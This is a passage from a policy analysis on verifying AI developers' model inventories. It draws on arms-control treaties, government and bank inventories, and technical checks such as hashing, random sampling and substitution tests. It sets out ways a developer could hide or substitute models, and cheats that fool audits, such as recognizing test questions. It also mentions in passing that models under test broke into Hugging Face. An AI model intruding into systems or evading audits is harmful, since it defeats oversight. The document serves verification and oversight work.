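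The most capable member would represent the family in each measurable respect, such as size or training computation. START similarly rated a new missile type by the most reentry vehicles it had carried in a test. A developer would submit full details for a new version only if it exceeded the previous best by, for example, 20 percent, and would otherwise report only its name.

The 20 percent rule has a loophole if each version is compared with the one just before it. Four successive increases of 19 percent would double a model's size without triggering a full report (1.19⁴ ≈ 2.01). Comparing each version with the last one the developer fully reported would prevent this.

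McKernon and colleagues also expect developers to put as many models as possible into one family to save work. They would hold every member to the requirements that apply to the most capable one, which gives developers a reason to separate weak models from strong ones. But an inventory could still give only the name of a version without safeguards, so families are better for organizing the list than for shortening it.

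### Hard cases

The table shows whether each of several awkward cases would add to a developer's count under the five units.

| Case | Training run | Set of weights | Derivative | System | Stored copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards trained out of a model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, once someone runs it | Yes |
| Outside safety filter switched off | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Adapter file | No | Only the small file | Yes | Yes, for each combination in use | Only the small file |
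| Merged model | No | Yes | Yes, with several parents | Yes, once someone runs it | Yes |
| Model still in its first training run | Yes | Yes, at each checkpoint | No | Only if someone uses it | Yes, at each checkpoint |
| Model licensed from another company | No | Yes | No | Yes, once someone runs it | Yes |
| Developer's own model, stolen | No | No | No | Not in the developer's count | Yes, but in unknown hands |

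Developers can remove some safeguards by training the model further, which changes its weights and therefore its hash. But many safeguards are separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers, and switching one off leaves the weights and hash unchanged. An inventory therefore has to record safeguards for each deployment as well as for each model.

A model also should not count as less dangerous because it has safeguards that staff could quickly remove. START allowed countries to lower the number of warheads attributed to some missiles. If they lowered it by more than two, they had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and fit a new one, which made it harder to put the warheads back.

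An adapter is a small file of additional weights that changes a parent model's behavior when loaded with it, but leaves the parent's file and hash unchanged. Ten adapters that staff could combine freely would allow 1,023 combinations, far too many to declare. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats each component of a weapon as a weapon, even when its owner stores the parts separately. On the same principle, a developer could declare each adapter as a derivative of its parent, and declare a combination only when someone deploys it.

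Developers make a merged model by combining the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. The result is a new set of weights, but it may belong to two families with different requirements. If the developer could choose the family, it would have an incentive to pick the one with lighter requirements, so the merged model should be subject to the stricter ones.

Theft and licensing make it unclear who should count a model. New START avoided most of this problem by forbidding the two countries to transfer their strategic weapons to anyone else, with an exception for existing cooperation. AI companies can license models to one another or run them in another company's data center. The developer and the licensee should both list such a model so that an inspectorate can compare their declarations. A developer cannot say where a stolen copy is, but it can report the theft and keep the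 model's hash on the list in case the file turns up.

Counting only training runs would miss stolen and licensed models, because the company holding them didn't train them. Companies should therefore have to declare any model they hold, regardless of who trained it.

### Compute thresholds and the one-third rule

A compute threshold is a counting rule as well, because it determines which models are large enough to count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximate formula for the training computation of some large language models:

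C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P is the number of weights (parameters), and D is the number of tokens, the pieces of words that make up the training text. A model with one trillion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, so computation is a convenient basis for a rule.

The guidelines allow a 30 percent margin of error in the compute estimate, so a developer could report 8 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵, just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

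The guidelines also treat whatever a company develops from its own model after the main training run as part of the same model. The 12 variants in the example would therefore not count as separate models. The 3 distilled models apparently would not either, since the Commission mentions distillation among the techniques that led it to define "model" broadly. On this reading, the developer's 215 sets of weights would count as one model.

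A different company that modifies the model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵ operations. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk.

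The rule is meant to identify who is responsible for a changed model without burdening every small business that adapts one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold, which is reasonable for that purpose. But the rule would be a poor basis for an inventory, because some of the most important derivatives would use far less than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning the trillion-weight model on 20 million tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, a millionth of the original training, and even a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

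Under the guidelines, a merged model's total includes the computation used to train the weights that go into it. Merging models from two separate runs of 6 × 10²⁴ operations would give 1.2 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the systemic-risk threshold even though neither original does. A distilled model's total excludes the computation used to train the teacher, but includes the computation used to generate the teacher's outputs if those outputs are not public. A small student of a very capable teacher could therefore remain below the threshold.

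A compute threshold could determine which training runs an inventory covers, since large runs matter most and are relatively easy to identify. The developer should then declare every finished model made from a covered run, including distilled models, however little compute each took.

### Deployment categories

Each entry also needs to state how the developer deploys the model. Five plain categories would cover most cases:

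- Stored: the weights are in storage, and nobody has permission to run them.
- Under test: people or software are measuring what the model does, and its output does not go into other work.
- Used by staff: employees give the model tasks and review the results.
- Acting autonomously in research: the model can change code, run experiments or start training without a person approving each step.
- Served to outside partners: selected people outside the company, such as customers or government testers, can use the model.

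These categories do not rank models by danger. A model under test can still do harm, as the models OpenAI was testing did when they broke into Hugging Face. A model can also belong to more than one category, since an outside partner may use the same model that employees do.

Apollo Research's definition of internal deployment covers "access and/or usage." Including access is useful for an inventory because an inspector can look up who has permission to use a model and what the model has permission to do. Reconstructing what everyone did with it would take much longer.

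One deployment could then mean one set of weights in one category, with a description of its tools, safeguards and users. Suppose the developer in the example tests 6 of its 15 finished models. It also lets staff use 4 of those 6, lets 2 work autonomously in research, and serves 1 to a partner. That makes 13 deployments of 6 models, with the other 9 in storage. A deployment might run one copy or thousands, so each entry should also include roughly how many chips the deployment uses.

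New START's distinction between deployed and non-deployed weapons is less reassuring for models, because a developer can load stored weights onto chips in minutes, while installing a missile in a silo takes heavy equipment and a crew. The inventory therefore has to include stored models and allow for frequent changes.

Suppose staff test a model in the morning, give it to engineers as a coding assistant at noon, and leave it running experiments by itself overnight. A declaration that recorded its category at 10 a.m. would be correct at that time but would omit the other two uses. If the company had to report every change, it would send several notices a day for this model alone, and most would be out of date before anyone read them.

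Cankaya proposes recording the computation itself, with monitoring devices that would capture enough evidence to identify every pass of data through a model, along with the hardware and the time. Inspectors could then establish what the model was doing at any moment without relying on categories. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) likewise say that identifying the models, data and code a developer used is central to checking almost any rule on AI. But they caution that many of the necessary technologies do not yet exist or have not been seriously tested.

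START handled changes more simply. It counted a deployed launcher as containing a missile even while the missile was out of it. A bomber newly equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as a cruise-missile bomber as soon as it left the workshop, but a heavy bomber converted to another type stayed in the count until inspectors had examined it or, if they did not come, until a 20-day period had expired.

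A developer could follow the same principle by declaring every category that a model has permission to be in. A new category would apply as soon as the developer granted permission. If the developer withdrew permission, the category would stay on the declaration until the inspectorate had checked the change or 20 days had passed. The developer would list the model in the example as under test, used by staff and acting autonomously in research, all on the same day. This would overstate the use of a model that ran experiments for only one night, but it would prevent the developer from moving a model into a less sensitive category just before an inspection and moving it back afterward.

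## The baseline: the first declaration and the records behind it

Once a developer and an inspectorate agree on what counts as a model and a deployment, the developer has to make its first full declaration, the baseline. The baseline lists every item the developer held on a set date and the location of each. After that, the developer only has to report changes, and the inspectorate can calculate what it should find at any later date. If a developer declares 15 finished models on March 1 and then reports two new ones and one deletion by June 1, an inspector who arrives on June 1 should find 16.

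The calculation works only if the first number is right. If a model is missing from the baseline, copying it or putting it to a new use triggers no notice, and the later updates still add up. The omission can therefore last for years without producing a contradiction in the developer's reports.

### The INF Treaty's first count

The United States and the Soviet Union built the baseline for the INF Treaty in stages. When they signed the treaty on December 8, 1987, they exchanged a memorandum listing the missiles, launchers and support equipment that each had possessed on November 1. The treaty text in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* required both to update those figures as of the day the treaty entered into force, June 1, 1988. Inspectors could check the updated figures only between 30 and 90 days after that date.

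According to an official history of the inspections, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the update gave the coordinates of every site to the second of latitude and longitude, with a diagram of the area open to inspection. The United States declared 2,332 items, including 846 missiles, at 31 sites. The Soviet Union declared 5,439 items, including 1,846 missiles, at 130 sites.

The baseline inspections ran from July 1 to August 29, 1988. American teams made 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams made 31 inspections. At the remaining Soviet site, the missile plant at Votkinsk, American inspectors set up permanent monitoring instead. Inspectors could look inside any building, container or vehicle big enough to hold a treaty item. According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the history, the two sides recorded 7,681 items, 90 fewer than they had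 declared. The Soviet Union had begun destroying missiles by then, which may account for part of the difference.

An American team also measured one missile, one launcher and one piece of related equipment, chosen at random from each Soviet missile system. Later American teams used these measurements to recognize treaty items. For an AI model, the declared hash would serve the same purpose.

The baseline also made location a test of compliance. Every intermediate-range missile had to be in a listed deployment area, at a listed support facility or in transit between them, and with a minor exception neither country could add sites. A move could take no longer than 25 days. The owner had to report the move within 48 hours after it ended and give the missile's location for at least one point in every four days of transit. Every six months, each side reported all changes to its figures and their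 net effect.

Under these rules, a missile found anywhere else was a violation, and the other side did not have to prove that anyone had meant to hide it. A developer could accept a similar rule that complete copies of its weights may exist only at listed sites. OpenAI would have struggled to follow such a rule in July 2026, when it had to remove checkpoint copies from the various places where researchers kept them.

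### Missiles that had already changed hands

In October 1989 the Soviet Union declared that it had destroyed its SS-23s, mobile missiles with a range near the treaty's lower limit. Five months later, the Roanoke Times' *Soviet-Made Rockets May Violate Pact* (1990) reported that an American military mission driving through East Germany had photographed what looked like a battalion of SS-23s with East German markings. Later that month, the newspaper reported that Soviet officials, asked by the United States, had confirmed sending such missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria.

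The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) reports that the Soviet Union transferred 72 missiles, 24 to each country, two years before the treaty was signed. Moscow argued that it had broken no rule, because it had sent the missiles before the signing to countries that were not parties to the treaty. The United States replied that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith, since the treaty was supposed to lead to the declaration and destruction of every SS-23.

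The Soviet argument had some basis in the text. The memorandum covered missiles that each party possessed on November 1, 1987, and did not require the parties to report what had happened to missiles they had built and given away. The Soviet Union declared 239 SS-23s in 1988, so the 72 abroad made up 23 percent of the combined total of 311.

In *The SS-23 Issue* (1990), Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee and a longstanding skeptic of treaty verification, drew a harsher conclusion. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had declared 200 SS-23s at signature and raised the number to 239 when the treaty entered into force. Soviet officials had therefore reviewed this category and still left out the missiles in Eastern Europe, which Hyde took as a sign that the omission was deliberate. The revision does make an oversight less likely, but the omission could also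 reflect the Soviet legal view that the missiles belonged to someone else.

Hyde also noted that the Pentagon had published an estimate of more than 75 SS-23s in 1988, so a declaration of 200 looked candid. A company's declaration of 15 internal models might similarly reassure an outsider who knew of four, even if the company had 20.

Baseline inspections could not have revealed the missing missiles. In the summer of 1988, American inspectors visited listed Soviet bases in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, while those countries' own SS-23s were elsewhere. The missiles became known only as the communist governments there fell. Ford (2020) writes in *Russian Arms Control Compliance* that the US government's concern about the transfers was resolved only after a long time. The countries concerned each decided to give up their shorter-range missiles, and according to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*,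 a scholarly history, they did not finish destroying them until 2002.

### Equipment moved or relabeled before the count

The CFE Treaty limited conventional weapons between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Its 22 signatories first exchanged data in Vienna on November 18, 1990, a day before signing. The Soviet figures alarmed the other signatories. The Soviet Union declared 63,870 tanks, artillery pieces and armored vehicles in the area, 55 percent fewer than the 141,780 it had held there in July 1988, according to a treaty history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

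The Soviet Union had destroyed, exported or converted some of the missing equipment, but it had moved much more of it east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. It moved over 50,000 items there in the last months of negotiation. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this was legal because no country had yet signed. A US Senate report on *The CFE Treaty* attributes the withdrawals partly to unilateral cuts and agreements with Eastern European countries, and partly to the Soviet military's wish to avoid destroying the equipment. The move also reduced the number of units open to routine inspection, from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000 according to the Federation's account of the data exchange.

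American officials at first suspected that the Soviet Union had understated its holdings by 20,000 to 40,000 items. That suspicion faded within a few months, largely because the Soviet foreign minister had sent Washington a letter in October listing what had left Europe. The letter matched the declaration, and in January 1991 American intelligence cut its estimate of the discrepancy to between 2,000 and 3,000 items. The Soviet Union later promised to destroy or convert 14,500 items east of the Urals by the end of 1995. Russia missed that deadline, citing the cost, and moved it to 2000.

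A dispute about relabeling was harder to settle. The Soviet military had reassigned three army divisions to the naval infantry and created new coastal defense forces, which it gave 813 tanks. It then claimed that the treaty did not cover naval units. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, says that even the corrected Soviet data left out almost 5,500 items in such organizations. All 21 other signatories rejected the Soviet reading, and President George H. W. Bush refused to send the treaty to the Senate.

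The two sides settled in June 1991. The *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) committed Moscow to offset the 933 tanks, 1,725 armored vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces in its naval units by cutting the same numbers elsewhere. Moscow also accepted challenge inspections of those units and agreed that, apart from stated exceptions, all land-based equipment of the listed types would count "irrespective of assignment," meaning whichever service owned it.

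An AI developer expecting a baseline could reduce what it has to declare more easily than the Soviet Union could. It could transfer a model to a foreign affiliate, store it in a country outside the rules, or call it a research prototype. Sending a two-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes less than half an hour. The developer could also keep a copy of a model it sent abroad, or retrieve it the day after the count, whereas the Soviet Union no longer had the missiles it gave away.

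A rule against relabeling is fairly simple to write. The developer would declare every set of weights above the agreed threshold, whichever team or affiliate holds it and whatever its stated purpose. To cover relocation, the declaration has to include everything the company controls worldwide. To catch earlier transfers, it also has to include models the developer used to hold, which is possible only if the developer has kept the records.

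### Whether the declarer knows its own holdings

Even a government that wants to give a full account may be unable to. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published *Plutonium: The First 50 Years*, which reported that the government had made or acquired 111.4 metric tons of plutonium and had 99.5 left in September 1994. Nuclear explosions, waste, radioactive decay and other known removals explained most of the gap. The remaining 2.8 metric tons were an "inventory difference", a mismatch between the records and what staff could measure.

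That was 2.5 percent of everything acquired, or 350 times the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. The department blamed imprecise early measurements, material stuck in equipment and bookkeeping errors, among other causes. Outsiders cannot easily tell such a gap from a hidden stock, a difficulty the IAEA had faced with North Korea's first report a few years earlier.

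A computer can count files exactly, so a developer cannot blame measurement error for a wrong declaration. Its errors would come from people who forgot a copy, never registered a model or misunderstood the rules. The United States made mistakes of that sort under START, which required it to exchange data on 35 inspected US facilities and send frequent notifications. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control Agreements*, a US government report covering 1995, acknowledges "some errors" and attributes them to the amount of reporting the treaties required.

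The closest precedent for an AI inventory is the US government's inventory of its own AI uses. Since an executive order of December 2020, federal agencies have had to list the particular jobs for which they use AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined these lists in its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Five gave comprehensive information on each use, and the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries. Some left out required details, such as whether a system was in use yet, and two listed things that turned out not to be AI.

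Later reviews found improvement in some places and the same problems in others. GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security's 2023 inventory still had gaps. By February 2026, GAO found the required information in the department's newest list, although EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the entries give little detail on how well immigration enforcement tools perform. The Justice Department's inventory grew from about 15 entries in 2023 to 241 in 2024, after it asked all 42 of its components what they were using. The increase probably reflects the more thorough search as well as new uses.

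The US Internal Revenue Service's record of its AI uses shows how omissions arise. The agency listed 10 uses in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of the 126, 43 had begun before the first list came out but did not appear in the internal inventory until 2023 or later. The agency also began work on a system for spotting possible insider threats in November 2022 but did not add it to the inventory until June 2025. Officials explained that the definition of AI kept changing and that word of the requirement took time to spread. GAO also found several tools for building criminal cases that were missing from the inventory entirely.

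GAO found the omitted tools by reading documents and interviewing officials. Checking whether every field in each entry was filled in, as in the review of Homeland Security, would not have revealed them.

The federal government's 2025 inventory listed 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, more than twice the previous year's total, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that agencies left the category blank for a significant share of them. In September 2026 an inspector general told the Small Business Administration to classify its high-impact uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

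A frontier developer is much smaller than the federal government, and its staff know what a model is, but it creates new models faster than an agency buys software. Its first declaration will probably contain mistakes, so the rules should allow time to correct them. The CFE signatories had 90 days, and a developer could have the same period to amend its baseline without penalty, as long as the inspectorate kept every version. The rise from 200 to 239 SS-23s was informative later because the Americans still had both numbers.

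### Bank model inventories

Banks have kept registers of their models for years under regulatory supervision. Their models are mostly statistical tools that estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default or how much a portfolio might lose. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on managing the risks of such models.

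The guidance told banks to keep information on models in use, under development and recently retired. Individual business lines could keep their own lists, but one designated party had to maintain an inventory for the whole firm. Each entry was to describe the model's purpose, its actual or expected use and any restrictions. It was also to list who was responsible for developing and validating the model, and the dates of its last update and validation. A variation that needed its own validation got a separate entry, cross-referenced to the model's other variations. Internal auditors were to assess whether the inventory was accurate and complete.

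Most features of a bank's model inventory would suit an AI developer. Because the inventory includes retired models, a bank cannot hide one by switching it off. Linking variations of a model would work equally well for AI models derived from other models. Bank examiners already have access to a bank's records and staff, so they can ask about a model that appears in a credit decision but not in the inventory.

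The comparison has limits because a bank seldom gains much by hiding a loan-default model from its supervisor. The inventory exists mainly to stop the bank from relying on bad estimates, which the bank also wants to avoid. An AI developer might have strong commercial reasons to conceal its best model, and its supervisor has no equivalent of a bank's loan files in which that model would show up. Bank inventories are therefore better evidence that a large company can maintain such a register than that it would do so honestly when it had something to hide.

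### What a developer's baseline would contain

The developer in the earlier example, with 15 finished models and 200 checkpoints, would submit 15 full entries and a list of hashes. The table lists the fields of a full entry and the internal records that could support each.

| Field | What the developer would enter | Supporting records |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A permanent code, never reused, with any internal nicknames | Experiment logs and project documents |
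| Hash | The fingerprint of the weights and the date of its computation | The stored file itself |
| Parent model | The identifier of every model it came from, including a teacher in distillation | Training settings and data records |
| Training compute | Operations used for this model and for its parents | Chip scheduling logs and cloud bills |
| Storage sites | Every place with a complete copy, including backups and outside cloud providers | Storage catalogs and transfer logs |
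| Deployment category | Every category that staff have permission to use, with tools, safeguards and approximate number of chips | Access permissions and usage logs |
| Responsible person | An employee who can answer questions and who signs the entry | Approval records and the staff directory |

The parent field connects the entries into a family tree, which makes some gaps visible. If an entry listed a parent that had no entry of its own, the inspectorate would know to ask about that parent. Naming a person responsible for each model gives the company someone to ask when the next update is due. This matters because the tax agency's omissions were partly a failure of communication.

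The supporting records are useful because different teams create them for different purposes. Engineers keep scheduling logs to allocate chips, and the finance department keeps cloud bills so it can pay them. To hide a model left out of the inventory, someone would have to alter both. Running for three weeks, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations in total. If the logs showed a job of that size with no matching entry in the inventory, the developer would need to explain it.

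Some of these records may be deleted before inspectors can check them. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, one developer reported logging all inputs and outputs from internal use and keeping them for at least 30 days. OpenAI referred to its general safety framework instead of choosing from the survey's list of safeguards. A log kept for only 30 days could be gone before a quarterly inspection, so the baseline rules would need to specify which records a developer must keep and for how long.

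The company's own auditors could test the declaration before anyone outside sees it. Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check a company's controls and report to its board instead of to the managers they examine. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish audits of a model's behavior, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. Auditing an inventory of models would mostly fall under systems, which they define to include logging, access to unreleased models and the protection of weights. They expect systems audits to be cheaper and less disruptive than testing models directly, because ordinary IT auditors have many of the necessary skills.

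Auditors could trace randomly chosen entries in the declaration to the files, then trace randomly chosen files and training jobs back to the entries. Only the second check can reveal a model missing from the declaration. Gomez and colleagues cite an average of about 110 days between major releases, so an auditor who visited once a year could be three releases behind.

Internal auditors would be good at finding honest omissions, but their assurance that nothing was deliberately left out would be less convincing, since the company pays them and chooses what its board does with their findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside auditors with access to private records, including how a company allocates its computing power. It defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it describes as the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily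 on information from the company. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the paper considers the top two levels not yet feasible. For now, an audited baseline would mainly show that a company had looked carefully for models to declare.

### Models deleted or transferred before the cut-off date

Developers routinely delete checkpoints to save storage, and most deletions in the weeks before a baseline would be innocent. But a company could also delete the model it least wants to declare, or falsely claim to have deleted it. Inspectors under the INF Treaty watched missiles being destroyed, which confirmed that those missiles were gone. The same method is weaker for models, because an inspector who sees a file deleted can't tell whether other copies are stored elsewhere.

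The baseline should include deleted models. It could cover every finished model that the developer held in the 12 months before the cut-off date. For each model it no longer holds, the developer would give the usual fields plus the date of deletion, the reason for it and the person who approved it. The developer would also have to keep the training logs after deleting the weights. For ordinary checkpoints, a hash and a date would be enough. A developer can compute a hash only while it still has the file, so it would need to start recording hashes before any rule took effect.

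For each transferred model, the declaration should name the recipient and state whether the developer kept a copy or could get one back, even when the recipient is outside the scheme. In 1988, inspectors could not have entered an East German army base under the INF Treaty, but if the memorandum had stated that 24 missiles had gone there, the United States could have raised the matter before ratifying.

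A longer look-back period would catch more maneuvering, but records get worse with age, and an honest developer might not be able to reconstruct what a departed researcher did three years ago. Twelve months seems a reasonable compromise for models, since new ones replace them so quickly.

A further safeguard, drawn from the INF Treaty, is to require the list twice. Both sides had named their bases at signature, so a base that either side emptied before the treaty entered into force stayed on record. The treaty counted it as eliminated, but inspectors could still visit formerly declared sites at short notice. A developer could likewise submit a preliminary list, sealed if necessary, when a government adopts the rule, and a full list when the rule takes effect. It would then have to account for every model on the first list but not the second.

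## Correctness: checking that declared models are what the developer says

Once the inspectorate has a baseline, it can test whether each entry is true. Under New START, inspectors did this by choosing individual missiles and comparing them with the other side's declarations.

### How New START inspectors checked an entry

Every missile and heavy bomber under the treaty had a unique identifier, which inspectors had the right to read. The United States and Russia exchanged detailed data on their forces as of March 1 and September 1 each year. Between exchanges, they notified each other when a missile or bomber moved. Inspectors could therefore arrive at a base with a recent list of what should be there.

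Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted the warheads on it. The hosts did not know which missile the inspectors would choose, so they risked being caught if they gave a false figure for any of them.

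START inspectors confirmed only that a missile did not exceed the maximum for its type, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

Both sides used the quota heavily. The State Department's 2012 *New START Treaty Implementation Update* reports that each made all 18 of its inspections in 2011, and that together they had exchanged over 2,300 notifications. By October of the treaty's second year, the United States had made 14 more inspections and Russia 12, according to the department's *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. The quota allowed up to 324 inspections from February 2011 to February 2020. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19, but notifications continued, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*. Inspections had not resumed when Russia suspended the treaty in 2023,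 three years before it expired.

### Why a small random sample can test a long list

Russia had 526 deployed missiles and bombers in early 2022, according to the Arms Control Association. Ten visits a year, each checking one missile, would cover about 2 percent of them. But if a tenth of the declared figures had been false, a random sample of ten from the whole force would have had about a two-in-three chance of including at least one with a false figure.

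The general formula gives the chance that an inspector misses every false entry:

P(miss) = C(N − F, n) / C(N, n)

Here N is the number of entries on the list, F is the number of false ones, and n is the number the inspector checks at random. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Suppose a declaration has 400 entries, 8 of them false, and the inspector checks 60 at random. The first entry checked has a 392 in 400 chance of being true. If it is, the second has a 391 in 399 chance, and so on. Multiplying the 60 chances gives about 0.27, so the inspector has about a 73 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. Raising that to 95 percent would take 124 checks. The inspector could instead check a new random 60 every quarter. If the false entries stayed on the list, four visits would have a 99.5 percent chance of finding at least one.

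The chance of finding a false entry depends much more on the share of entries that are false than on the length of the list. With 4,000 entries and 80 false ones, 60 checks would still have about a 70 percent chance of finding at least one. Sampling is much less likely to catch a single lie. If a list of 400 entries contained only one false entry, 60 checks would have a 15 percent chance of finding it.

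The arithmetic holds only if the developer commits to the list before learning which items the inspector will choose, and can't alter an item afterward. In Cankaya's design for verification between rival governments, the developer hands over hashes of its records before the other side chooses which records the developer must produce.

Such sampling can deter lying without catching every lie. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography, under which a party that wants its cheating to stay secret is deterred if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. At a 73 percent chance of detection, a developer that was caught would have to lose at least 1.4 times what it hoped to gain.

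### Comparing stored weights with the declared hash

The hash comparison is the simplest check for AI models, and it is quick. Software that reads two gigabytes a second would take about 17 minutes to hash a two-terabyte model. The developer in the earlier example has 15 finished models, so an inspector could check one copy of each in a little over four hours. Sampling becomes useful for checking the 75 stored copies across five data centers and the far larger number of outputs the models produce.

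The inspector has to control the program that computes the hash, because a dishonest developer could rig its own program to print the declared value without reading the file.

An honest developer could also fail this check by running a compressed version of a declared model. Developers often quantize a model, storing each weight with fewer bits, to make it cheaper to run. The quantized file has a different hash from the original, even though staff may regard the two as the same model. The declaration should therefore include the hash of every version that staff run.

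A developer could also keep the declared weights on a disk for inspectors while its staff used a different model, so inspectors have to check which model is producing the outputs.

### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

The obvious test is to give the declared model the same input and compare the outputs, but an honest developer can fail it because a model's output can vary between runs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though the software always chose the most likely next token.

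The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

A chip running a model does an enormous number of such additions. Their order depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many requests the chip is processing at once. The resulting differences in the sums are usually too small to matter, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Everything the model writes after that token may then be different.

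An inspector can allow for differences between honest runs by measuring them and setting a tolerance, but the tolerance also lets a dishonest developer deviate within it undetected. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that inspectors may not need one. When Cankaya fixed the type of chip, the software, the number format, the way the work was split across chips and the number of simultaneous requests, the results matched to the last bit. The exceptions were a few routines for quantized models, which add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

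Most of these conditions rarely change while a model is running, so the developer would mainly have to record the number of simultaneous requests at each step. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the results of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, so an inspector would not need identical hardware. His experiments varied the chips, software and workload but did not include anyone trying to cheat.

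### Checking which model is in use

**Re-running sampled outputs.** If an inspector can load the declared weights, the most direct method is to sample outputs from the developer's records and check whether the declared model would have produced them. Models usually choose each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. An inspector who knows the seed can predict almost every choice.

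Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, collecting about a million tokens under each of nine configurations. The inspector feeds the recorded text through the declared model in one pass and measures how far each token falls short of the one the model would have chosen. When both sides ran the declared model, over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, even on different hardware. The test distinguished a heavily quantized version from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, and for the largest model the smallest changes were hard to detect when the honest runs came from different types of chip.

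The method requires no extra computation from the developer, and running such models costs the inspector a few dollars per million tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also tried one deliberate cheat, adjusting the randomness of a quantized model until its outputs looked, on average, as likely as the original's. A simpler statistical test then did little better than guessing, but the test using the seed still worked.

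The inspector needs the weights for the re-run, so it would probably have to take place on the developer's premises, under rules that keep the weights secret. If that were possible, the method would suit an inventory well, because a small sample could reveal an undeclared model. If an undeclared model had produced 1 percent of the recorded outputs, and one output were enough to expose it, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of doing so.

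**Statistical tests for a substituted model.** An inspector who can't load the weights can still ask a model questions and compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. These tests can raise false alarms because developers legitimately change a model's instructions, reasoning effort and other settings. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tried six existing tests on services that sell access to coding agents. Three raised an alarm in every audit of an honest service that had switched off the model's reasoning mode.

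In Lu and colleagues' test, the auditor records how the claimed model behaves under each permitted setting, then rejects the claim only if none of those settings can explain all the evidence. They evaluated the test on eight claimed models, with 44 models involved in total. With the false-alarm rate set at 1 percent, it caught 97 percent of substitutes on average. It was least reliable for merged models. A blend of one declared model with up to a quarter of its predecessor behaved so much like the declared model that it was hard to detect with any test.

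An audit takes as few as six coding sessions plus some separate questions. Preparing for it takes 24 to 96 sessions for each of six to nine settings.

Lu and colleagues also tested several deliberate cheats. When a service sent a quarter of its traffic to a substitute, one round of tasks caught it in 71 to 100 percent of audits, depending on the model. A cheat that recognized the separate questions and answered half of one set with the real model cut detection of two very similar substitutes to 15 and 10 percent. A simple program could also recognize almost all of the audits that used artificial coding tasks, but only about 1 percent of those that used real problems from the same software projects as other users' requests. An inspector should therefore draw test tasks from the company's ordinary work.

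Applying this to an internal model is also harder because only the developer has the model, whereas an auditor of a public model can get trusted answers from its maker. An inspector would have to watch the developer load the file with the declared hash, and then record the model's answers as a reference for comparison.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of audits. Lu and colleagues normally allow a 5 percent false-alarm rate per audit. At that rate, an inspector who tested all 13 deployments in the earlier example would have a 49 percent chance of at least one false alarm, even if every entry were true. An alarm should therefore lead to a second test before anyone accuses the developer of lying.

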